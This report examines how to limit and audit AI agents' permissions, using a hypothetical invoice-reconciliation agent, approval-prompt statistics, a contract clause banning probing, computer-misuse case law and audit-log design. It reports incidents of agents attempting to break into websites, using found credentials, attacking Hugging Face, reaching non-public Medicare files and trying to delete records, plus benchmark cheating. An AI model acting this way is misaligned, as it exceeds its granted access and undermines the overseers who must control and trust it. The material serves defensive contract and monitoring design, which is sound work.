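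*Beyond OAuth* (2026) attributes the problem to the form permissions take, rather than to the difficulty of predicting which ones a task needs. A user who wants to transfer a quarter of one bank balance to another account has described the task exactly, but no fixed scope can express "a quarter of the balance", so the bank has to grant a general right to make transfers. The paper proposes PAuth, which treats the task itself as the permission and leaves no permission in place afterwards. *Authorization Architectures* objects that a task description can be ambiguous and that a prompt may be manipulated to include more than the user intended.

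### Asking a person about the rest

Whichever method the retailer uses, some invoice will eventually need an operation that nobody listed. MCP, the protocol that connects models to tools, recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed. When an unlisted operation is needed, an approval gate lets the retailer decide whether to allow it before the agent acts.

The approval must cover no more than the agent needs. "Allow invoice agent 7 to read contracts?" is too broad because a "yes" covers every supplier, indefinitely. A better request is "Allow invoice agent 7 to read the contract with supplier 118, once, before 5 p.m. today, to check the discount on INV-2093?" This specifies the operation, the resource and the expiry. A request to send an email or make a payment would also have to specify the recipient or the amount. Zhou and Zhang would add what the extra access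 makes possible and whether a less intrusive route exists, so the finance manager would also learn that the agent had found no earlier invoice with the same discount.

Expiry is easy to get wrong. MiniScope gives the user four options, borrowed from mobile phones: always allow, allow once, allow for this session, and don't allow. A user who taps "always allow" to get one invoice processed grants a permanent permission. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and maintaining least privilege for as long as the access lasts. An agent can have approval for every contract it opens and still end the year with permissions that no current job requires.

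People may also approve requests without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users of its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times. Some turned the prompts off, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. In August 2026, the company made automated review the default for most individual and team plans. One reason, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, is that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

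Most of the prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. Hyrax's blog post about the change reports more direct evidence from a test with commands known to be dangerous. People stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, while the automated reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. The share people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

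Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. This is plausible, but users may reject a plan because it would produce bad software, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how well they spot danger. Anthropic also gains from fewer interruptions, since its customers get more work out of the product. Dangerous commands in a coding session also don't closely resemble a short question about a supplier whom the finance manager knows. Still, a reviewer who misses more than four in five dangerous commands is a weak final safeguard.

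### Fewer requests

These results strengthen the case for writing a good list in advance. If the retailer required approval for every call, the finance manager would get more than 2,500 prompts a month. With five operations on the list, she gets at most 15, each about something unusual.

Zhu and colleagues estimated how often users would have to confirm permissions by simulating three months of requests to a Gmail agent. MiniScope needed a confirmation for 18% to 60% of the requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. When a language model played the user, MiniScope needed a quarter as many confirmations as a system that required separate permission for each operation. It needed fewer because its grants are broader, with one approval covering every operation in the same scope. Real users might be more or less cautious than the simulated ones.

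Reusable rules can reduce the number of requests further without permitting everything. Several calls may carry out a single decision, so Zhou and Zhang would let an approval stand as long as its conditions hold. For example, the finance manager could approve a rule that if an invoice shows a discount missing from the order, the agent may read that supplier's contract on the same day. A dishonest supplier could trigger the rule by inventing a discount, but the agent would open only that supplier's contract. If the rule covered 12 of the 15 cases, three requests would remain. Janus, one of the systems in their survey, applies the user's standing rules first and passes the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user.

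Other researchers try to predict what a user would decide. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that predicts from context which data a person is willing to share. Zhu and colleagues see promise in such predictions but warn that the models are still unreliable. Learning from past approvals adds another problem, because if the finance manager approved the last 50 requests without reading them, the system will learn to approve the next one.

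The number of requests also depends on how the agent explores. It may have to look around before it knows which plan will work, but looking usually requires less access than acting. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest authorising the two stages separately. The retailer could let the agent see which suppliers have a discount agreement without showing it the terms. The agent would then know on the first morning which contracts it needed. Instead of sending the finance manager 15 requests over the month, it could send one request naming all 15 contracts, which she could review as she would a plan. This only works if the accounts system can show that an agreement exists without revealing its terms.

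### How much excess access agents have

The largest recent survey figures come from the password company 1Password, which surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms in May and June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that agents accessed unapproved data at about four in ten organisations. Across the survey, agents accessed roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved. Forty percent of developers gave agents persistent access, which continues after the task ends. Among developers who use agents, 33% said their company had suffered a breach or security incident linked to excessive permissions for non-human accounts.

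1Password is building a credential broker, so it benefits if companies worry about excess access. The figures also depend on what staff know about their own systems. One administrator in the survey called the audit trails for non-human accounts "basically nonexistent", and anyone with records that poor can only guess how much data an agent touched. The answers are decent evidence that excess access is common, but "twice as much" is a rough estimate. The survey also compares agents' access with what was approved, not with what their tasks needed. If an agent has to read a contract to settle a real discount but lacks permission, reading it exceeds the agent's approval but not what the job requires.

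In a smaller but more direct check, Zhu and colleagues in 2025 compared the permissions requested by the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services with the permissions those connectors needed for their advertised functions. Six connectors requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that permitted 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and it could have changed or deleted emails although its interface offered only reading. ChatGPT's Notion connector requested permission for 32 operations when it needed 13. Claude's Gmail and calendar connectors requested nothing extra, but its Google Drive connector included an optional scope for changing and deleting files. The developers knew which functions their connectors offered, so the unpredictability of agents cannot explain the excess permissions.

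### Counting access against use

None of the three experiments on deriving scope used tasks from real work. Language models wrote the tasks for MiniScope and ASTRA, and Tsai and Bagdasarian wrote theirs by hand. Zhu and colleagues explain that few public records of real requests exist and that using private ones would raise privacy concerns. The tasks were also short compared with a month of invoices. According to *Authorization Architectures*, researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and they should count wrongly refused access and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

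The retailer could collect the missing numbers from its own logs. For each invoice, it would record which operations the agent could use, which ones it used, how often it asked for more, and whether it finished. If the agent has permanent access to the six operations, there are 6 × 500 = 3,000 combinations of an operation and an invoice. The agent uses 2,515 of them, so 16% of the access is unneeded. With a key to all 40 operations, there are 20,000 combinations and 87% of the access is unneeded, although the agent does the same work. Testing only the agent's behaviour would miss this difference, which is why Zhou and Zhang want benchmarks to count unused permissions too.

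An agent can use permissions it doesn't need, however. One that opens a contract for every invoice would score perfectly on this measure, since it uses everything it has. The retailer would therefore have to check, for a sample of invoices, whether a less intrusive plan would have produced the same result. It would also have to check whether the clerk can finish the invoices that the agent abandoned, and with which permissions. If, after several months, nearly all requests concerned a few operations such as reading contracts, the retailer could write rules for those and would have its list. If new kinds of request kept arriving at the same rate, no list would be enough, and the retailer would have to rely on the finance manager reading each request properly.

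## Does a ban on probing hold for an agent pursuing a goal?

An agent that lacks permission to read a supplier's contract can ask the finance manager for it. It can also try to read the contract anyway, or look for another way to get it, and the ban on probing exists to prevent that. The retailer's rewritten clause doesn't help here because it doesn't cover attempts that the accounts system refused. To cover them, the retailer has to decide which attempts it objects to, since an agent that plans as it goes will sometimes request something it isn't allowed to have without anybody intending harm.

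### Five acts that "probing" can mean

Suppose invoice INV-2093 shows a discount that is missing from the order, and the agent is not allowed to read contracts. It might do any of the following.

| Act | What the agent does | Under ordinary clauses |
|---|---|---|
| One refused request in good faith | Requests the contract with supplier 118, gets a refusal and stops | Unclear |
| Retries with changed inputs | Requests the same contract under other numbers or file names | Unclear |
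| Listing everything the credential can do | Tries all 40 operations to see which ones work | Unclear |
| Testing for weaknesses | Sends deliberately faulty requests in the hope that the software releases the contract | Forbidden |
| Using a credential found elsewhere | Finds the finance manager's password in a scanned document and logs in as her | Usually forbidden, but by clauses on passwords and access |

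The Atlassian and Cisco bans fit an agent that sends faulty requests but not one that tries out a valid key. Arctic Wolf's broader ban, read literally, makes a single mistaken request a breach. An operator whose agent makes thousands of calls a month would break such a clause almost immediately, and the retailer would probably stop enforcing it.

Retries are the hardest to classify. An agent that misreads a contract number, gets an error and corrects the number has a good reason to change the input. But if the system refused the request because the agent lacked permission, trying another number is an attempt to get a different answer from the retailer. A clause can therefore distinguish the two cases by the reason for the refusal, provided the system reports it.

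Listing permissions by trying them is also risky because some of the 40 operations change the accounts. For example, a test payment that succeeds transfers real money.

The retailer's rewritten clause also has a gap for found credentials. It limits what the operator may do with "the retailer's credential", which the operator could take to mean only the key the retailer issued to it.

### How an agent can learn its limits without testing them

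An agent may probe its credentials only to find out what they allow. The retailer can remove this reason for probing by telling the agent what it may do.

The simplest way is a readable grant, a version of Schedule A that software can load at the start of each job. It would list the five operations, the expiry date, the conditions in the gateway's policy (such as approval for matches above €10,000) and the person to ask for anything else. Someone has to keep it up to date, because listing an operation that the accounts system no longer allows will cause refusals.

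Token introspection, which the IETF standardised in 2015 as RFC 7662, gives the current position instead. The caller sends a token to the authorization server and asks about it. For invoice agent 7, the reply might be:

```
{
  "active": true,
  "scope":  "invoice.read order.read delivery.read supplier.read match.write",
  "aud":    "retailer-accounts",
  "exp":    1793610600
}
```

If the finance manager had withdrawn the grant five minutes earlier, the reply would show only that the token was not active. The IETF designed introspection for systems that receive tokens, such as the accounts system. The server must require callers to prove that they are allowed to use it, so that strangers can't test guessed tokens. The retailer would therefore have to let the operator's agent ask about its own token. The reply also leaves out the gateway's rules, so introspection can't replace the readable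 grant.

Finally, a service can name the missing permission when it refuses a request. An older OAuth standard, RFC 6750 from 2012, provides an error called "insufficient_scope", and the service may include the scope the caller needed. An agent that receives this error with "contract.read" attached knows which permission to request. Some services prefer to answer "not found" when a caller may not see a record, because a plain refusal would confirm that the record exists. That makes sense against strangers, but an agent can't distinguish this answer from the response to a mistyped record number, so it has good reason to try another number. The retailer loses little by being more open with a company it has hired.

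An agent can still ignore this information. But if it has a list of its permissions and tries the other 35 operations anyway, the operator can hardly say that it was trying to find out what it was allowed to do.

### A stop-and-report rule

The retailer could add the following rule to its contract, and the operator could put the same text into the agent's instructions:

> (1) The agent reads its current grant before each batch of invoices. (2) If a refusal names a missing permission, the agent does not request that record or operation again in any form. It may correct an input only if the refusal names the input as the error. (3) The agent may finish the invoice with other operations in Schedule A. If it cannot, it leaves the invoice to the operator's clerk and goes on to the next one. (4) The agent uses only the credential that the retailer issued for this job. If it comes across another,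 it reports where and does not use it. (5) Within one hour of a refusal, the operator tells the retailer the invoice number, the operation and the missing permission. (6) A single refused request that the operator reports on time is not a breach. The operator is in breach if the agent repeats a refused request, tries operations to find out which ones work, tests for weaknesses or uses another credential, even if the attempt fails.

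Point (3) lets the agent look for the same discount on earlier invoices. But if it came across a copy of the contract attached to one of them, it would have to leave the copy alone and report it.

The gateway can enforce part of the ban. After a request is refused for missing permission, it can block every further request for the same record until someone at the retailer has dealt with the report. It can't stop the agent from bypassing it and logging in as the finance manager. The retailer needs an ordinary safeguard against that, such as a code sent to her phone.

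The rule will work better if stopping counts as an acceptable result. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and found that they behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and plenty of time and computing power. An agent expected to finish every invoice faces an impossible task when a discount appears only in a contract closed to it. The operator could give the agent ten minutes per invoice and count a correct report as finished work. This advice is inferred from one company's account of a very different job, but it is easy to follow.

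### Fifty alarms a month

If the retailer treats every refusal as a warning, it may get many false alarms. Suppose the agent makes 5,000 calls a month because it reads many records twice. If 1% of them meet an innocent refusal, for example because a colleague has just locked an invoice, the alarm goes off 50 times. At ten minutes each, the checks take more than eight hours. If the agent also probes once that month, only one alarm in 51 is genuine, and the person checking them may have stopped looking closely. In the coding sessions that Hyrax described, people caught far fewer dangerous commands once they had seen 50 prompts.

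The stop-and-report rule allows a better alarm, because it permits one refusal but not a repeat. With 5,000 calls for 500 invoices, each invoice takes ten calls. If innocent refusals occur independently at a rate of 1%, the chance of two or more on the same invoice is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.4%

or about two invoices a month. In practice innocent refusals tend to come in bursts, because an expired token makes every call fail until the agent renews it. The alarm should therefore count only refusals for missing permission.

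An agent could still try each of the 35 forbidden operations on a different invoice without repeating itself. To catch that, the retailer can also count how many different operations the system refuses in a month and investigate when there are more than three. An agent whose work regularly needs more than three unlisted operations probably has the wrong grant anyway.

### What agents did in 2026

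Agents on research tasks as routine as the invoice job have done much more than make a single request that was refused. Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies the behaviour of AI systems, found signs of this in public records of web traffic that appeared to come from AI agents. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempts to break into websites in May and June, all by agents that were looking up ordinary information. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added two more. The table includes some counts from Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.

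| Website | Date in 2026 | What the agents wanted | Hostile requests | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | A photograph | 7 | Not established |
| Data USA | 28 May | Education statistics | 12 | Direct, according to Transluce |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Divorce records from 1905 to 1911 | 13 of 899 | Similar behaviour, but no confident attribution |
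| US Department of Education | 17 June | School statistics | One attempt among more than 200,000 requests | Likely; OpenAI was still investigating in late September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Pharmaceutical statistics | A small number | Direct, according to Transluce |

None of the five attempts appears to have succeeded, although the public records are incomplete. The Education Department found no effect on its website or databases, and Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say* reports that Canada's cyber security centre said it saw no sign of a compromise. That same summer, however, an OpenAI model did reach non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal.

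In the 40 seconds before the attempt on the Education Department, the agents sent a series of requests with unusual values for the state they were asking about. Cable and colleagues say they cannot tell why. The requests could have been clumsy retries or the start of a test for weaknesses. A grantor looking at its own log would face the same uncertainty, which is a good reason to ban repeated requests after a refusal, whatever the agent was trying to achieve.

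The agents seem to have escalated gradually. In the earliest clear case, on 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested them directly, then tried increasingly elaborate routes as each one failed. Cable and colleagues think agents may have learned such behaviour during training, but say the evidence does not prove it. Transluce develops AI oversight tools and so benefits from interest in the problem, but it has published the data behind the reports, so others can check its interpretation.

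An OpenAI agent also found login details for a US Census Bureau website that somebody had left exposed online, and used them to retrieve publicly available data. The attribution is certain because OpenAI confirmed the case in late September. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports that the company accepts that the agent should not have used the credentials. Hindustan Times adds that OpenAI did not regard this or the other incidents at US agencies as breaches. That describes the outcome fairly, but an agent that uses any password it finds would also use one that opens private records. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that OpenAI found no use of credentials and no access to accounts at the Securities and Exchange Commission.

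Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that the models visited these sites during training and evaluation, and that OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations its models may have affected. OpenAI expects its review to take months, so that number may rise. Other developers' models show similar tendencies. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's October 2026 post about MiniMax, GLM and Grok models trying to get round website restrictions while working on public benchmarks. The post does not establish that any succeeded.

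These reports give no rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many similar jobs the agents finished without incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%) with safeguards switched off. An agent that overstepped once often did so again in the same run. The rate should be lower for customers using a finished product with its safeguards on, but the test does not show how much lower.

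### Testing the ban itself

The retailer can't conclude from any of this that an agent would ignore its ban. The websites had not granted the agents access under a contract, and there was no Schedule A to read. Some of the agents broke published usage policies, but Transluce had no access to their instructions or reasoning, so it is unclear whether they had read those policies. None of the reports compares agents that knew about a ban with agents that did not.

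*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) comes closer to such a comparison, though for a different kind of rule. The benchmark gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Clearer instructions reduced cheating, as did an option to stop and flag the task for a person, but the effect varied widely between models. This supports the stop-and-report rule in principle, but passing a faulty test differs from getting past an access limit, and the models are now a year or more old.

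A direct test could give agents a copy of the accounts system and invoices that they can finish only by reading a closed contract. One group would receive only the goal, a second would also receive the ban, and a third would receive the goal, the ban, a readable grant and somewhere to send a report. The researchers would count each of the five acts separately, and also count the invoices each group finished correctly. If the ban alone made no difference but the reporting channel did, operators would know they had to provide a channel. If neither made a difference, the retailer would have to rely on narrow credentials and the gateway, and the ban would mainly determine who pays.

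Such a test would have to be large. If agents without the ban overstepped in 8% of runs and the ban halved that to 4%, researchers would need about 550 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to repeat the test for each new model. Agents may behave differently even within one incident. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that some of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face refused to take part.

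### Open and closed gates in computer-misuse law

A grantor might hope criminal law already forbids what its contract leaves unclear. In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which also lets victims sue for damages. It covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have.

The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of exceeding authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login but was allowed to use the database only for police work. The court ruled six to three that he had not broken the statute, because a person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are closed to them, not by using open ones for a bad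 purpose. The court compared this to gates that are either up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can close one too.

The breadth of the credential therefore matters legally for the retailer too. If the operator's key works for 40 operations and the agent opens customer records, only the contract forbade it, and it is uncertain whether a contract counts as a closed gate. If the key works for only five operations, the gate is clearly closed for the rest. But the system then refuses the request and the agent obtains nothing, and a claim of this kind requires that the defendant obtained information. American law also punishes attempts, which raises the question of what somebody intended. Of the five acts, logging in with another person's password fits the statute best, because the password is a technical barrier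 and belongs to somebody else.

The access must also be intentional, which causes the same difficulty as the word "knowingly" in the Vorys clause. The employee who started the agent at nine wanted it to reconcile invoices and had no idea that it would use the finance manager's password at eleven. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unsuccessful attempts to gain access, but it similarly requires the person to know, when causing the computer to act, that the access is unauthorised. An operator that keeps running the same agent after the retailer has complained would find it harder to claim ignorance, so the retailer has a practical reason to put its first complaint in writing.

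### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute over Perplexity's shopping assistant shows how much may depend on technical details. The district judge who blocked the assistant in March 2026 found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on an earlier case against the company Power Ventures, and on the fact that Perplexity had carried on after Amazon told it by letter to stop. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case, then overturned the order on 4 August.

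Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person and not a software tool. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's shop. Because those servers never contact Amazon's directly, the judges concluded that the customer is the one who accesses the shop. In the Power Ventures case, by contrast, the company's own systems had sent messages through Facebook.

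ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's remark that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". Cooley reads the ruling as allowing a different result for an agent that has more autonomy or communicates more directly with a website's servers. The ruling concerned only a temporary order and two anti-hacking laws, the CFAA and its Californian equivalent, so contract claims remain possible.

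Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on 10 September the judges left their ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then challenged the factual basis of the ruling in an amended complaint, claiming, according to Constantin, that Perplexity's own servers contradict what the company told the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's employees had done, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December she had cut back the amended suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). No court has yet finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

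Unlike Perplexity's assistant, the invoice agent runs on the operator's computers and calls the accounts system directly, with no customer's machine in between. This point decided the Perplexity appeal, so a court that followed the same reasoning could more easily find that the operator itself had accessed the accounts. The retailer would still have to prove that somebody at the operator intended the unauthorised part of that access. Under the stop-and-report rule, it would need only the log entry for the repeated request.

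## Can monitoring and audit rights show who authorised what?

A log entry for a repeated request helps the retailer only if it shows which software sent the request and who authorised it to act. Contracts usually cover this in one clause on monitoring and audit, which gives the retailer the right to watch the work as it happens, inspect the records afterwards, and hear promptly from the operator when something goes wrong. An operator can honour one of these three rights and neglect the others.

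In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) consider it impractical to prevent all misuse by agents that find new tools and partners while they run. They therefore want the system to keep a faithful record of all events that affect authorisation, for use as they happen and in later audits.

### What each right needs

The invoice agent makes about 5,000 calls a month. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take a person nearly 14 hours, mostly spent on harmless reads. Live monitoring therefore requires a program that checks every call against alarm rules, and somebody with the power to stop the agent when an alarm goes off. The program must also receive the data within seconds, so a monthly file from the operator would arrive too late.

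Inspection can wait for the monthly file, but the records must be complete and searchable, and the operator must keep them long enough. Searching can become expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents. The retailer's log is much smaller, but nobody will read all of it either, so an auditor must be able to filter it by agent, grant or type of action.

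Prompt notice needs a deadline, a named recipient and a clear definition of what the operator must report. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the takeover because it did not consider it a security incident. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the wiki case fits neither category cleanly. The retailer can avoid this argument by requiring notice of specific events, such as any operation outside Schedule A or any use of another credential, even if the operator does not consider them serious.

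OpenAI has since published its own rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company aims to report simple cases publicly within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify another organisation, have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face would have been one of these. OpenAI can warn the affected organisation before it reports publicly, but a retailer that copied these deadlines into its contract would have no deadline for the incidents most likely to harm it.

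### The Medicare portal

The Australian Medicare case shows how much difference a notice clause could make. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. It reached non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. The table compares these events with a hypothetical contract that requires notice to a named contact within 24 hours of discovery.

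| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the clause would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent reached non-public files | Nothing |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documented the access | OpenAI would have had to give notice by 13 August |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public | The notice would have come four weeks earlier |
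| 11 September | Staff found the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | A named contact could have read it sooner |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | They could have done this in August |

The government heard about the access 84 days after it happened. The clause would have cut this to about 56 days. OpenAI did not know about the access for the first 55 days, so only better monitoring, by either side, could have shortened that period. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. He also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper use of the internet. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed the company to tell New South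 Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts". An operator could give the same reason under a clause that requires notice of "confirmed" incidents. The notice deadline should therefore run from the first reasonable suspicion, and the clause should allow an incomplete first notice. The retailer would get some false alarms, but it could suspend the credential while the operator investigated. Kwon has come to the same view and told the hearing that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

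None of these sources mentions a contract between OpenAI and Services Australia, and the agent got in through a public interface without an account. A grantor can put a notice clause in its contract with an operator, but only the law can require notice from an operator that has no contract with the grantor. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

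A legal duty to give notice does not guarantee speed, however. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an official audit of Services Australia's reports to the privacy regulator. The agency sent 117 of 165 notices, or 71%, at least 50 days after it became aware of the breach. The retailer should therefore set a consequence for missing the deadline, for example by making the operator pay for any loss that a timely notice would have prevented.

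### What an entry should contain

Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their actions and intent in a verifiable way, but they don't propose a method. For the invoice job, each entry in the audit trail could record the grant, the person whose authority the agent used, the agent and its version, the requested action, the decision, any approval, and the result. When the agent marks the €18,400 invoice from an earlier section as matched, the entry might look like this:

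```
entry:      2317
time:       2026-11-02 14:06:31 UTC
grant:      G-12, reconcile supplier invoices until 2026-12-31
person:     retailer/finance-manager
agent:      operator/invoice-agent-7, model M-4, instructions v18
action:     match.write  INV-2051  result = "matched"  amount = 18400
decision:   held under policy 41, rule 3; allowed after approval
approval:   retailer/finance-manager, 14:05:50, this invoice only
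result:     completed, accounts reference 88213
```

The gateway should write the log entry, since an agent that reports on its own actions can leave some out. The gateway can take the person and the agent from the token if the token has an "act" field. The decision and the result need separate fields because an approved call can still fail. The accounts reference lets an auditor find the same operation in the accounts system's log.

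The model version is useful when the retailer discovers an error. Suppose the operator introduced model M-4 on 1 November and the retailer finds three false matches a week later. The retailer can then filter the trail for M-4 and recheck only the invoices that model handled.

If the agent logs in as one of the operator's clerks, without the gateway, the accounts system records only this:

```
time:       2026-11-02 14:06:31 UTC
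user:       operator/clerk-2
action:     match.write  INV-2051  result = "matched"
result:     completed, reference 88213
```

The entry is consistent with the information in the accounts system, but it names the wrong actor. The retailer can't see that an agent made the match, which model it used, or whether anyone approved it. If the match is false, the clerk can blame the agent and the operator can blame the clerk. The retailer might guess from the speed of the work that software did it, but that would be weak support for a damages claim. Ibrahim and Li would forbid this kind of impersonation.

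### Hash chains

Either company might want to change the audit trail after a dispute begins, but a hash chain makes such changes visible. It uses fingerprints calculated with a hash function, as SUDP does.

1. The gateway calculates the fingerprint of the first entry and stores it with that entry.
2. For each later entry, it joins the previous fingerprint to the new entry and calculates the fingerprint of both together: *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ), where *e*ₙ is entry number *n*.
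3. At the end of each day, it sends the latest fingerprint to the retailer and the operator, and each keeps a copy that the other can't change.

Suppose someone later changes the amount in entry 2317 from €18,400 to €8,400 to hide that the match needed approval. This changes the fingerprint of that entry and therefore of every entry after it. An auditor who recalculates the chain will get a final fingerprint that differs from the one both companies stored. Deleting an old entry or inserting a new one has the same effect. Without the third step, a person with control of the log could change the entry, recalculate the whole chain within seconds and leave no trace.

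An intact chain proves that nobody has altered the entries since the companies stored the fingerprint, but the entries could have been false when they were recorded, and the gateway could have missed some actions. If the agent bypasses the gateway and uses the clerk's login, the chain stays intact even though the trail has no entry for that action.

To find missing entries, the retailer has to compare the trail with a second record. If the accounts system logged 2,500 completed operations under the operator's account in November and the trail contains 2,496, four operations bypassed the gateway or the gateway failed to record them. An action that neither system logs, such as copying a supplier's prices into another program, will not show up in this comparison.

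### METR's review of the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed outside inspection of agents' records so far concerns the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with OpenAI to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000.

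The reviewers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The reviewers could trace instructions from one agent to another. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. A log that records only an agent's identity and its calls would not show where its instructions came from.

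They found it harder to establish the order of events, because the transcripts did not give the time of each action. They estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to check the time. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. That is accurate enough to follow an attack over several days, but it might not be enough to show whether the finance manager approved a payment before or after the agent made it.

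Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that agents had deleted or edited some messages. They saw agents try but never saw one succeed, and they thought it unlikely that anything important had changed. But by 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the messages, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July. A hash chain, with its hashes stored out of the agents' reach, would have shown whether anyone had altered older messages.

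The reviewers had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A retailer that hires an auditor should ask which model the auditor uses, and prefer a model that did not do the work under review.

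The agreed scope did not cover other questions, such as how training had produced the behaviour and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. METR estimates that a full investigation of the causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Access to prompts and reasoning

Grantors have good reasons to ask for an agent's instructions and written reasoning as well as a list of its actions. The instructions show whether the operator included the contract's limits, and the reasoning may show that the agent followed an instruction planted in an invoice. Under Mayer Brown's advice, the customer would get the agent's instructions as well as the logs. For serious incidents, METR wants outside investigators to learn how an agent's reasoning developed and whether the agent tried to deceive people.

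Operators can raise two objections. If one agent works for several clients, its prompts and reasoning may contain the other clients' data. The same records may reveal how the operator built its product. OpenAI relied on the second objection in the METR review. The reviewers could read the raw reasoning on site, and their private report quoted more than 100 passages, but OpenAI let them publish only 30 verbatim "for IP reasons". The reviewers paraphrased others and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms and asked for a neutral investigator with editorial independence.

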